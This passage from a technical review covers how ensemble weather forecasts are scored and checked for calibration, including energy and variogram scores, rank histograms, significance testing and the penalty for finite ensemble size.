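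Lagged members are not interchangeable, because those started more recently are more accurate, so the usual match between spread and error does not strictly apply to this benchmark. Brenowitz and colleagues mostly compare each model's spread with that of the physics-based forecast instead. A lagged ensemble does track a real one to some extent. At five days, the CRPS of ECMWF's lagged and operational ensembles rose and fell together from date to date. But the method tests the underlying single-forecast model, not a system designed to produce an ensemble.

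### Models trained as ensembles

The near-tie is therefore a result about models published in 2023 and does not apply to learned models that generate their own spread. Multi-step training need not remove spread if the objective rewards it. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on the CRPS of two members, finishing with sequences of up to eight six-hour steps. The ensemble's spread-to-error ratio was close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days, and its fields kept their fine detail.

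FGN also improved on GenCast by similar amounts in both kinds of score, on average 5.8 per cent in the RMSE of the ensemble mean and 6.5 per cent in CRPS, which blurring would not produce. The advantage narrowed for some quantities as lead time grew. For 10-metre wind speed, it fell from 10.4 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent, as one would expect when both models approach climatology.

Other recent models also do well in both kinds of score. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, report gains over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in both CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE in 15-day forecasts. Beyond the second week, VistaCast's spread-to-error ratio was the closest to 1 among the models compared for most variables. Some models are still weak at short lead times. *U-Cast* (2026) describes a learned ensemble with competitive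 CRPS that is slightly underdispersed at short to medium range.

### Whether a difference is larger than chance

A year of daily forecasts contains fewer than 365 independent cases, because a stagnant high-pressure system can make a whole week easy or difficult to predict. If the score difference between two models has a correlation of r from one day to the next, and the correlation decays geometrically, n days are equivalent to about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, a year is equivalent to about 122 independent days. Doubling the number of stations less than doubles the number of independent cases, since neighbouring stations share the same weather.

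Evaluators should subtract one model's score from the other's for each start date before averaging, which removes most of the variation caused by some days being harder to forecast than others. If the two models' daily scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the average difference is less than a third of what it would be if the models were scored on separate, equally variable days.

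Kocsis and Baran used block resampling to account for correlation in time. They averaged each model's score over all stations on each of 79 days. They then built a new series from randomly drawn blocks of consecutive days, with varying lengths, using the same days for both models. They repeated this 2,000 times and calculated 95 per cent intervals from the resulting skill scores. Drawing single days would have broken up spells of similar weather and made the intervals too narrow.

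Testing many lead times raises the chance of a false positive. Across 15 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 54 per cent. Correlation between neighbouring lead times lowers this chance, but it remains above 5 per cent. Kocsis and Baran found that, after one kind of post-processing, the IFS ensemble was significantly better than AIFS ENS up to day 4 and again on day 15. The run of early differences is more convincing than the isolated late one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) addresses the problem of multiple tests with 90 per cent bands designed to contain the whole skill curve at once.

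A smooth curve of scores against lead time can still have a large sampling error. Scores at neighbouring lead times come from nearly the same days of weather, so chance can shift the whole curve up or down without making it jagged. The smoothness of Brenowitz and colleagues' curves therefore doesn't support their claim that sampling error is insignificant. The shaded bands in Zambon and colleagues' plots show how much the learned models' results varied over five training runs, not how much they would change in another year.

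## How well does the energy score detect wrong dependence between places and variables?

A forecast that is right for each place can still lead to a bad decision if it gets the dependence between places wrong. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* gives the example of a manager of several solar plants who must decide a day ahead which ones to shut down for maintenance and how much electricity to sell. If the forecast misses the relation between the plants, the manager may keep only those in one area running, and one bank of cloud could then cause a shortfall. Because the energy score is strictly proper, such a forecast scores worse on average than the true distribution, but strict propriety does not determine how much worse.

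### The 7.4 per cent bound

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, calculated the penalty for a forecaster who knows the mean and variance of two normally distributed, equally variable quantities but gets their correlation wrong. The penalty is largest when the two are perfectly correlated and the forecaster treats them as independent. If the standard deviation is σ, the expected energy score is then 0.798σ for the true distribution and 0.857σ for the independent forecast, which is 7.4 per cent more.

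Less extreme errors cost much less. Pinson and Tastu's simulations put the penalty for forecasting a correlation of 0.4 when it is really 0.8 at under 2 per cent. The exact values for this and some other cases are:

| True correlation | Forecast correlation | Rise in expected energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.4% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5% |

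When the true correlation is 0.8, a bias of about 0.15 standard deviations in both variables or a standard deviation about 20 per cent too large also worsens the energy score by 1 per cent. The last two rows show that overestimating a correlation worsens the score more than underestimating it by the same amount. Pinson and Tastu point out that this gives forecasters less reason to stop assuming independence.

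They also found the score about 50 times as sensitive to errors in the mean as to errors in the variance. That factor partly reflects the errors they plotted, which ran up to 15 standard deviations for the mean and up to 11 times the true value for the variance.

With more than two variables, the worst case is still a forecast that treats perfectly correlated variables as independent. The penalty grows with the number of variables but levels off at about 14.8 per cent.

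### Why the penalty is so small

The average squared distance between a member and the outcome is the squared bias plus the total variances of the forecast and of the outcome, whatever the correlations between components. Correlations affect only how much the distance varies from draw to draw. If the components are independent, their large and small differences average out, so the distance is nearly the same every time. The distance varies much more if they move together, which lowers its average slightly because taking the square root compresses large values more than small ones.

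In a field with many nearly independent parts, almost all distances are close to their typical value. If b is the length of the bias vector, and V_F and V_G are the total variances of the forecast and the outcome, the expected score is approximately

$$\mathrm{ES}\approx\sqrt{b^2+V_F+V_G}-\sqrt{V_F/2}.$$

The correlations have dropped out, and only the mean error and the total variance remain. The effect of the correlations appears in the next term of the approximation. For normal forecasts of n equally variable components with the right means and variances, they raise the expected score by a fraction of roughly

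$$\frac18\cdot\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat\rho_{ij}-\rho_{ij})^2,$$

where ρ̂ is the forecast correlation and ρ the true one. This is one eighth of the average squared error in correlation over all pairs. It gives 12.5 per cent for the worst case, fairly close to the exact 14.8, though it is less accurate for only two or three variables.

Most pairs of places on a weather map are far apart and nearly unrelated, both in the forecast and in reality, so they add almost nothing to this average. Suppose a map has 1,000 places and the forecast correlation between each place and its 20 nearest neighbours is wrong by 0.5. The average squared error is then 0.005, and the energy score rises by only about 0.06 per cent.

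Sampling noise can easily hide a difference that small. Pinson and Tastu describe a wind power application with 645 variables and a year of hourly forecasts. Even with ten members per forecast, computing the average energy score took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores. This computing time limited the number of members, which made the scores less certain.

### A published gap that exceeds the bound

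Pinson and Tastu note that some published differences are well above their bound "for reasons we cannot explain". One of their examples is the wind study by Schuhen and colleagues. The regional version with zero correlation had an energy score of 2.43 m/s, 21 per cent higher than the 2.01 m/s for the version with a fitted correlation, although the MAEs were nearly equal. When Schuhen and colleagues fitted the parameters separately at each station, the difference was 22 per cent.

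Sampling noise is too small to explain the reported average difference of 0.42 m/s. Schuhen and colleagues scored both versions with 10,000 random draws for each of 19,282 cases, so the noise from the draws is far below 0.001 m/s. An unusual year of weather cannot explain the difference either, because the fitted correlations were so small that omitting them, with the variances unchanged, would change the score by at most about 0.1 m/s for any single outcome.

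The distributions for the separate wind components don't seem to have been wide enough to produce a gap of this size, although Schuhen and colleagues describe the zero-correlation forecasts as overdispersed. A normal forecast with an MAE of 2.79 m/s would need about 2.2 times the correct standard deviation to reach an energy score of 2.43. The copula-coupled ensemble drew its eight members from the same distributions, and its rank histogram was nearly flat. Its bivariate MAE of 3.00 m/s is also what eight draws with the correct spread should give.

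The most likely explanation is therefore an error in sampling or scoring the zero-correlation forecasts. For example, using the variance instead of the standard deviation would make them about 2.2 times too wide. This is conjecture, but these results are not good evidence that the energy score is sensitive to correlation. This doubt does not apply to the method with fitted correlations, which newer methods are still compared with. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) finds that several newer bivariate methods, including a neural network, improve on it.

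### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 as a more sensitive test of dependence. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) summarises their reasoning: univariate scores can already assess each component, so a multivariate score should concentrate on how the components vary together. The variogram score compares the differences between pairs of components:

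$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{ij}\Bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Bigr)^2.$$

The weights w_ij are often all 1, but an evaluator can give more weight to places that are close together. The exponent p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2.

Suppose the temperatures in two towns each have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The squared difference between the two temperatures averages 0.4 °C². A forecast with the same standard deviations but a correlation of 0.4 predicts an average of 1.2 °C², three times as much, yet this error raises the energy score by only 1 per cent.

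The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, and it misses some serious errors. Pic and colleagues note that it cannot detect a bias that is equal in all components, because the bias cancels in every difference. It also ignores the sign of each difference. If the north is 5 °C warmer than the south in every member, but the south is in fact 5 °C warmer, the forecast still gets a perfect score. Errors in variance and correlation can also offset each other. For two normally distributed temperatures with equal means, a standard deviation of 1 °C with a correlation of 0.5 gives the same score as a standard deviation of 1.41 °C with a correlation of 0.75. An evaluator should therefore report the variogram score together with a score such as the CRPS, which detects errors in the individual components.

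### Testing significance instead of relative change

Ziel and Berk argue that a score's sensitivity depends on how large the score difference between forecasts is compared with its variation from case to case, not on its size as a percentage. Adding 100 to every energy score would shrink every percentage difference without affecting any comparison between forecasts. They measure sensitivity with the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is the average score difference between two forecasts on the same cases, divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

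A repeat of Pinson and Tastu's experiment used 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws from each forecast. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by only 5 per cent. The variogram score rose by 25 per cent, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and covariances, rose by 175 per cent.

The scores differed much less in the significance tests. With a true correlation of zero, the test statistic reached about 4 at a forecast correlation of 0.4 for the energy and Dawid–Sebastiani scores, and at 0.6 for the variogram score. A forecast correlation of 0.4 raises the expected energy score by only about half a per cent in this case, so a difference that small can be clearly significant.

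In another experiment, Ziel and Berk set the true correlation to 0.71 and made six wrong forecasts that were equally hard to tell from the truth by likelihood. Some had the wrong mean, some had the wrong variance, and two had the wrong correlation (0 and 0.89). Over 64 repetitions with 256 outcomes each, the energy score's average statistic was between about 3 and 8 for every wrong forecast. The variogram score did not detect a shift in the mean that was the same for both variables.

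Their hardest test simulates a household whose electricity use peaks in exactly one of three morning hours, because someone takes a shower at six, seven or eight. One wrong forecast had the correct distribution for each hour but independent peaks, so about 30 per cent of mornings had no shower and about 4 per cent had three. With only 32 outcomes per repetition, the energy score detected this forecast and the six other wrong ones, with average statistics between about 4 and 14. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each missed some of them.

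These results depend on having far more draws than a weather ensemble has members. In the shower example, 16 draws were far too few for most of the wrong forecasts. Three of them needed about 1,000 draws before the statistic levelled off, and for the forecast with independent peaks even 16,384 may not have been enough. With nine hours instead of three, the statistics fell for almost every score. The experiments support using the energy score with a few variables and a very large sample, but they don't show that it would detect wrong correlations in a global field from 50 members.

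Ziel and Berk also forecast monthly airline passenger numbers a year ahead. Making the random errors in successive months perfectly dependent left the CRPS at 28.3 but raised the energy score from 121 to 197. This 63 per cent rise is hard to reconcile with a bound of 15 per cent, and the estimator is a more likely cause than the dependence. In their simulations, they computed the spread term only from distances between consecutive draws. If they did the same here and the perfectly dependent paths were in sorted order, consecutive paths would have been almost identical and the spread term close to zero.

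### A less favourable result from financial data

Alexander and colleagues reached a different conclusion, using error rates and relative scores instead of significance tests. They fitted eight forecasting models to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight variables in each data set. They then treated each model in turn as the true one and simulated 5,000 outcomes from it for each date. The error rate is the share of outcomes for which a wrong model scored better than the true one.

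When the true model had correlations that changed over time, the average error rates were:

| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 39–42% |
| Energy score | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 50–54% |

Alexander and colleagues conclude that the variogram score with p = 0.5 generally works best. This conflicts less with Ziel and Berk's findings than it seems to, because Ziel and Berk tested only p = 1, which had about the same error rate as the energy score in Alexander and colleagues' tests. These tests also support Ziel and Berk's objection to relative change. Averaged over all the data sets and true models, wrong models scored 78 times as high as the true one with p = 2 but only 1.23 times as high with the energy score. Yet p = 2 had the worst error rate. Its average was so high because a few very large differences dominated it.

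The study provides less evidence about dependence. Its wrong models also differed from the true one in the distributions of the individual variables, so a score could identify them without detecting the wrong dependence. An error rate for single outcomes ignores the size of the differences in score, so a score that is wrong on 40 per cent of days can still rank two forecasts correctly over a year.

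*Regions of Reliability* directly measures the probability of detecting an error. It generates outcomes from a known distribution, introduces one of 19 kinds of error into the forecast, and calculates how often a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the error. This probability depends on the number of variables, outcomes and ensemble members. The study's scores, including the energy and variogram scores, generally failed to detect some basic errors under realistic conditions.

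### Local energy scores

Computing the energy score over small neighbourhoods avoids averaging a local error over thousands of unrelated pairs. In a neighbourhood of 17 places where every forecast correlation is wrong by 0.5, the approximation above gives a penalty of about 3 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent for the map of 1,000 places.

Lang and colleagues define such a score on a graph that links each grid point to its 16 nearest neighbours. For a difference d between two fields, the distance around point n is

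$$\|d\|_n=\sqrt{\sum_{j\in N[n]}a_{nj}\,d_j^2},$$

where N[n] is the point and its neighbours, and the weights a_nj are equal and sum to one. The graph energy score is the ordinary energy score with this distance, averaged over all grid points by area. Unlike rectangular patches, the neighbourhoods overlap fully and also work on irregular grids or station networks. Like a patched score, it can still miss wrong dependence between distant places.

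Lang and colleagues also define two scores that use only the differences between neighbouring points. The graph variogram score uses the size of each difference, and the graph edge energy score also uses its sign, so it can detect a temperature gradient that points the wrong way. Neither score can detect a bias that is the same everywhere, so both need to be combined with a score of the values themselves.

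### Training the same model on different scores

Lang and colleagues trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS that differed only in the score they were trained to minimise, so comparing them shows whether the choice of score affects the forecasts. One version minimised the CRPS, one the global energy score, and one the graph energy score plus a small contribution from the global energy score. All three had a resolution of about 1°, learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2020, and finished training on forecasts of up to 12 six-hour steps. None of the scores tested the dependence between variables, such as temperature and wind.

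Outside the tropics, the three versions showed no noticeable difference in CRPS on a 1.5° grid. In the tropics, the version trained on the graph energy score appeared to do best, and the version trained on the global energy score was somewhat worse than the other two. With only three training runs, part of this difference could be due to chance. Training on whole fields therefore gave no general advantage over training on each grid point separately.

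### Spectra as a check on small scales

A spectrum separates a field into waves of different lengths and gives the variance at each length. Comparing the spectra of forecasts with those of ERA5 shows whether the members have realistic variability at small scales, even when the forecasts have nearly the same scores.

Lang and colleagues made this comparison for twelve training objectives, using a smaller model and forecasts from 84 start dates in 2022. They compared the spectrum of each field's change since the start of the forecast with the spectrum of the corresponding change in ERA5. The objectives that used only the CRPS or only the global energy score constrained small-scale variability poorly, and the energy score had no apparent advantage over the CRPS.

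This is to be expected if small waves contribute little to the total variance. Suppose they account for 1 per cent of it and a forecast doubles their variance. The total variance then rises by 1 per cent, and in a high-dimensional field the expected energy score rises by less than 0.001 per cent. With normal distributions, the penalty in CRPS at each grid point is just as small. If the training objective barely changes when the small waves are wrong, training will do little to correct them.

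Objectives that scored different scales separately produced more realistic spectra. In one approach, Lang and colleagues smoothed the fields over widths of roughly 100, 200, 400 and 800 km and scored each resulting band. In another, they added a score of the spectral coefficients, which give the strength and position of each wave. This helped less when they left the weights unadjusted, but with suitable weights for different wavelengths and variables, the results were very similar to those of the first approach. They conclude that these weights can matter at least as much as the method, and that the choice of multivariate score matters less.

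A forecast with a perfect spectrum has the right variance at every wavelength but can still put every storm in the wrong place, because the spectrum contains no information about where the waves are. The spectrum is therefore useful alongside the energy score but cannot replace it.

The experiments used small models, a coarse grid and a short training schedule. Lang and colleagues aimed only for weights of roughly the right size. They note that larger models or longer training might improve the objectives that do not separate scales. Results could also differ at higher resolution, where it is harder to keep fields spatially coherent.

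## Which further checks show whether an ensemble is calibrated?

The forecasts for Hungarian cities showed that a lower energy score does not guarantee better calibration. The average of any strictly proper score depends both on calibration and on how well the forecasts distinguish one occasion from another, so an informative forecast can have a better score despite faults in its calibration.

### Splitting a mean score

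Collect all the occasions on which a forecaster issues the distribution F, and let π be the distribution of the outcomes that followed. If the forecaster is calibrated, π equals F. With S(P, Q) again standing for the expected score of forecast P when outcomes come from Q, the average score on those occasions is S(F, π). The best possible score with the same information is S(π, π). Now let C be climatology, the distribution of outcomes over all occasions. Averaging over everything the forecaster issued gives

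$$\text{mean score}=\underbrace{\overline{S(F,\pi)-S(\pi,\pi)}}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\overline{S(C,\pi)-S(\pi,\pi)}}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{S(C,C)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The S(π, π) terms cancel, and S(C, π) averages to S(C, C) because an expected score is linear in the distribution of the outcome. Bröcker (2018) proves this in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* for any strictly proper score when the outcome has finitely many categories. For the energy score, miscalibration is half the average squared energy distance between F and π, and discrimination is half the average squared energy distance between C and π. The uncertainty term is the same for every forecaster.

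*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends the result to other kinds of forecast and gives a simple example. Suppose a temperature's departure from the seasonal average is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, each normal with a standard deviation of 1 °C. One forecaster always issues climatology. Another sees the predictable part with an error of variance 0.5 but treats this estimate as exact. A third knows the predictable part but reverses its sign. The table splits the mean squared error, whose uncertainty component is 2, and also lists the CRPS of the full distributions.

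| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.798 |
| Noisy | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.697 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.651 |
| Sign-reversed | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.390 |

The noisy forecaster is miscalibrated, but on both scores it beats climatology, which is calibrated but uninformative. The sign-reversed forecaster is the most informative but has the worst score.

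Real rainfall forecasts show the same pattern. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, evaluated ECMWF's 52-member ensemble at four European cities in 2015 and 2016. Its one-day-ahead forecasts for Frankfurt had a CRPS of 0.75 mm, with an uncertainty of 1.21, a miscalibration of 0.34 and hence a discrimination of 0.80. Climatology has no miscalibration but would have scored 1.21 mm. Post-processing improved the CRPS considerably. Methods that assume a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better, while more flexible ones were better calibrated.

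The size of the miscalibration term depends on how the evaluator estimates π. An ensemble almost never issues the same distribution twice, so each group of identical forecasts contains a single outcome. If the evaluator recalibrated within these groups, each recalibrated forecast would be the outcome itself, and the whole CRPS would count as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. For the same Frankfurt forecasts, three other methods gave miscalibration terms of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.18 mm. The lowest value comes from a version of Hersbach's decomposition, which is quick to compute but can produce a negative discrimination term.

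Estimating π is much harder still for whole fields, because the evaluator would need many occasions when the forecasts were similar at every place. The evaluator can split the CRPS into its components at chosen places, but needs other diagnostics for the joint forecast.

### Rank histograms

To build a rank histogram, the evaluator sorts the members on each occasion and records the outcome's rank among them, breaking ties at random. If the members are 12, 14, 15 and 19 °C and the outcome is 16 °C, three members lie below it and its rank is 4 out of 5. The histogram shows how often each rank occurs. For a calibrated ensemble of M members, every rank has a frequency of 1/(M + 1).

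A U-shaped rank histogram means the outcome is too often near or beyond the edge of the ensemble, which usually indicates too little spread. A dome shape means the outcome is too often in the middle, as happens when the spread is too large. If the bars slope down from left to right, the outcome usually has a low rank, so the ensemble is too warm. An upward slope means the ensemble is too cold.

Small samples can produce any of these shapes by chance. A year of daily forecasts from 50 members puts only about seven outcomes in each of the 51 bars, and chance typically changes a bar's count by two or three. Merging the ranks into 17 groups of three makes the shape easier to judge.

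A flat histogram does not prove calibration, because opposite errors can cancel. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives an exact example, the "unfocused" forecast, which fits the temperature setting above. Half the members of a large ensemble come from the correct distribution. The other half come from the same distribution shifted by 2 °C, upwards on some days and downwards on others, with equal probability. The outcome tends to rank low on days with an upward shift and high on days with a downward shift, and these effects cancel exactly, so the histogram over all days is flat. Yet the CRPS is 0.807 °C, slightly worse than climatology's 0.798 and far worse than the correct distribution's 0.564.

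Separate histograms for different kinds of forecast show the fault. When the mean of this ensemble is 2 °C above the seasonal average, the outcome comes from the lower of its two halves about 98 per cent of the time, so the histogram for those days slopes steeply. When the mean is 2 °C below average, the histogram slopes the other way.

### The spread-error relation

Suppose that on a given day the M members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with mean m and variance σ². The outcome differs from m with variance σ², and the ensemble mean differs from m with variance σ²/M. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add:

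$$\mathbb{E}(\bar{x}-y)^2=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}=\frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2.$$

The ensemble variance, computed with the divisor M − 1, has an expected value of σ². If the ensemble is calibrated, the squared error of its mean, averaged over many days, should therefore be (M + 1)/M times the average ensemble variance. This factor is 1.02 for 50 members and 1.125 for eight. Leaving it out would make the spread of a calibrated eight-member ensemble seem 6 per cent too small.

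Evaluators should average the variances before taking the square root. In the earlier example of settled and unsettled days, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 °C, the average standard deviation is 1 °C, but the root-mean-square error of a large calibrated ensemble's mean is 1.118 °C, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest underdispersion.

The distance identity for the energy score compares the same kinds of distance unsquared, so a few very bad forecasts affect it less. It also depends on more than the variance. Suppose a forecaster who cannot tell those two kinds of day apart always issues a normal distribution with the average variance, 1.25. The spread-error relation then holds exactly, but the distance identity fails because the mean member error is 1.235 °C and the mean distance between members is 1.262 °C.

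The difference is larger for vectors. The re-paired ensemble in the earlier wind example fails the distance identity but satisfies the spread-error relation exactly, because mean squared distances do not depend on how the vector's components are related. Squared errors do make bias easier to remove, since the evaluator can subtract the squared mean error at each place. When forecasts are verified against observations, the evaluator must also subtract the variance of the observation errors.

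### Why matching spread and error can mislead

The unfocused forecast passes the spread-error check too, with a variance of 2 and a mean squared error of 2, and it satisfies the distance identity. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, explain how this can happen even without an overall bias. They compare the statistics of members and outcomes over the whole evaluation period, not day by day. Let σ²_X be the variance of a single member over that period and σ²_Y that of the outcome. Let c_XX be the covariance between two members and c_XY the covariance between a member and the outcome. For an unbiased ensemble, some algebra gives

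$$\frac{M+1}{M}\,\overline{\text{variance}}-\text{squared error}=(\sigma_X^2-\sigma_Y^2)-2\,(c_{XX}-c_{XY}).$$

Calibration requires both brackets to be zero, but the spread-error check requires only that they cancel. For the unfocused forecast, σ²_X is 4 and σ²_Y is 2, while c_XX is 2 and c_XY is 1. The members vary too much from day to day, and they correlate more strongly with each other (0.50) than with the outcome (0.35).

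Dirkson and Buehner therefore propose checking, for each place and lead time, whether members and outcomes have the same mean, whether they have the same variance over the period, and whether a member's correlation with the outcome equals its correlation with another member. They also warn that widening an ensemble until its spread matches its error can make the forecasts worse. Even when widening helps, it may not correct the underlying fault. The noisy forecaster above has a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 1.5, which looks like simple underdispersion. Raising the variance to 1.5 satisfies the spread-error relation but lowers the CRPS only from 0.697 to 0.691 °C. Moving the mean a third of the way towards climatology and setting the variance to 1.33 lowers the CRPS to 0.651 °C.

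Another check is whether errors are larger on days with more spread. The correlation between spread and error measures this poorly. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that it need not be high even for a perfect ensemble, and that it should be larger where spread varies more from day to day. With perfect forecasts for the settled and unsettled days above, the correlation between spread and absolute error is only 0.51. If the two standard deviations were instead 0.9 and 1.1 °C, it would fall to 0.13. Grouping the days by spread and applying the spread-error relation within each group avoids this problem, because the relation should hold in every group if the ensemble is calibrated.

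### Turning a field into one number

Vectors have no natural order, so a vector outcome has no rank among the ensemble members. A multivariate rank histogram therefore uses a pre-rank function, which turns each vector into a single number. The evaluator applies this function to the outcome and every member, then ranks the outcome's number among the members' numbers as before.

Suppose three members forecast the temperatures in Paris and Reims as (18, 17), (20, 22) and (23, 21) °C, and the outcome is (21, 18). If the pre-rank is the average of the two temperatures, the members have values of 17.5, 21 and 22, and the outcome has 19.5, which is rank 2 of 4. If the pre-rank is the absolute difference between the two temperatures, the members have 1, 2 and 2, and the outcome has 3, which is the highest rank. If the outcome's difference kept ranking highest over many forecasts, the ensemble would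 be underestimating the contrast between the cities, even if it forecast their average well.

In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) tested several pre-rank functions on simulated forecasts with known faults. One experiment used 20 members, ten variables and 10,000 cases, and another used fields on a 30 × 30 grid. Two of the functions, the average rank and the band depth, come from *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* by Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz.

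| Pre-rank of a vector | What the histogram reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank: how many of the vectors it equals or exceeds in every component | Bias and its direction | Wrong variance, and nearly everything in high dimensions |
| Average rank over the components | Bias and its direction | Wrong variance |
| Band depth: how central it is among the vectors | Too much or too little variance or dependence | The direction of a bias |
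| Energy score against the ensemble | That something is wrong | What is wrong |
| Mean of the components | Bias in the overall level | Errors that leave the mean unchanged |
| Variance of the components | Wrong contrast within the field | Whether variance or dependence is at fault |
| Differences between neighbours, relative to that variance | Wrong dependence at short distances | Bias and wrong variance |
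| Share of places above a threshold | Wrong extent of heavy rain or gales | Errors that leave this share unchanged |
| Difference between directions | Features stretched the wrong way | Other faults |

The multivariate rank fails in high dimensions because one vector is rarely below another in every component. With ten independent components, a member lies below the outcome in all ten only once in 1,024 cases. Nearly all vectors then have the same pre-rank, and breaking the ties at random makes the histogram flat whatever the ensemble's quality.

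The energy score has a different weakness, in that its histogram has much the same shape for almost every fault. The evaluator scores each member against an ensemble that already includes it, but the outcome is not in that ensemble, so it usually scores worse. Allen and colleagues suggest that counting the outcome as an extra member might help. They prefer to use several simple functions, each aimed at one feature, such as the mean, variance or dependence. This makes the histograms easier to interpret, but the evaluator must choose in advance which faults to look for.

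### Copula calibration

Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, propose a check that depends only on the copula, or dependence structure, when each component is already calibrated. Let H(y) be the forecast probability that every component is at most as large as in the outcome y. H(y) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single variable, but not for several. For two independent variables, for example, it should exceed 0.81 in only 1.9 per cent of cases. The evaluator therefore finds the probability that a random draw from the forecast has a value of H no larger than H(y). This probability should be evenly spread, and its histogram replaces the rank histogram.

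If the two variables are in fact perfectly correlated, H(y) exceeds 0.81 in 10 per cent of cases, about five times as often as the independent forecast implies. Very low values are also too common, so the histogram has too many cases at both ends.

Ziegel and Gneiting compared this histogram with the multivariate rank histogram for 50 variables. All three forecasts gave each variable the correct distribution, but two had the wrong dependence between variables. With eight members drawn from each forecast and 4,000 cases, the rank histograms showed the faults poorly, whereas the new histograms were clearly uneven. The comparison favours the new method partly because that method uses the full forecast distribution, which also makes it suitable for post-processed forecasts issued as a formula. When the ensemble itself is the forecast and has many members, the two histograms look nearly identical.

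### Testing whether a deviation is real

A histogram may look uneven only by chance. Knüppel and colleagues describe a general way to build a test of calibration, which is to choose a function that turns each forecast and outcome into one number, then compare that number with its distribution under the forecast. They recommend using proper scores because a score is sensitive to every aspect of a forecast. The energy score suits ensembles because it needs only a sample, while the logarithmic score suits forecasts with a known density.

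Of the two tests described earlier, the one based on the distance identity is easier to interpret, but the one based on ranks is better at detecting faults. Both can allow for correlation between successive days. But the unfocused forecast would pass both, because its outcomes and its members have the same distribution relative to the centre of the ensemble.

These tests assume a fixed evaluation period. If a forecasting centre repeated an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level every day, it would eventually get a false alarm. Allen and colleagues use e-values, which allow continuous monitoring. Suppose a nine-member ensemble forecasts one day ahead, so that each of the ten ranks should occur 10 per cent of the time, but past cases suggest 20 per cent for the lowest rank. If the next outcome has that rank, the evidence against calibration doubles. Outcomes with ranks that have been rarer than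 expected reduce the evidence. The centre multiplies these factors day by day and can reject calibration at the 5 per cent level as soon as the product reaches 20. A plot of the product also shows when the evidence built up, such as during one season or after a model upgrade. Longer lead times and the use of several pre-rank functions at once both require corrections.

### Checks to report beside the energy score and MAE

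| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Mean error at each place and lead time | Separates bias from wrong spread |
| Spread-error ratio with the factor (M + 1)/M, for groups of days with similar spread | Shows whether the ensemble identifies the uncertain days |
| Variance of members and outcomes over the whole period, and the correlations between them | Exposes excessive swings that cancel in the spread-error ratio |
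| Rank histograms by season and by ensemble mean | Show the type of error, and opposite errors that a single histogram would hide |
| Multivariate rank histograms for the mean, variance and dependence of the field | Show faults in joint behaviour that may barely change the energy score |
| Miscalibration and discrimination terms of the CRPS at selected places | Show whether a better score comes from calibration or from information |

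## How do the number and kind of ensemble members change the score?

An 8-member ensemble usually gets a worse energy score than a 50-member ensemble from the same model, even though both sample the same distribution. An evaluator comparing models whose ensembles differ in size has to remove this effect. The standard correction is simple, but it works only for some kinds of ensemble.

### The finite-size penalty

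Suppose the M members are independent draws from a forecast distribution. The mean member error then has the same expected value for every M, because each member is on average equally far from the outcome. The spread term depends on M. The usual estimator averages over M² ordered pairs, and in M of these a member is paired with itself, at a distance of zero. Only the other M(M − 1) pairs contribute, so the expected score is

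$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{ES}_M=\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\frac{M-1}{2M}\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|=\mathrm{ES}_\infty+\frac1M\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|,$$

where ES_∞ is the expected score of an unlimited ensemble. The penalty for a finite ensemble is therefore the spread term divided by M. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, gives this result for the CRPS, and scoringrules extends it to other scores with the same structure, including the variogram score.

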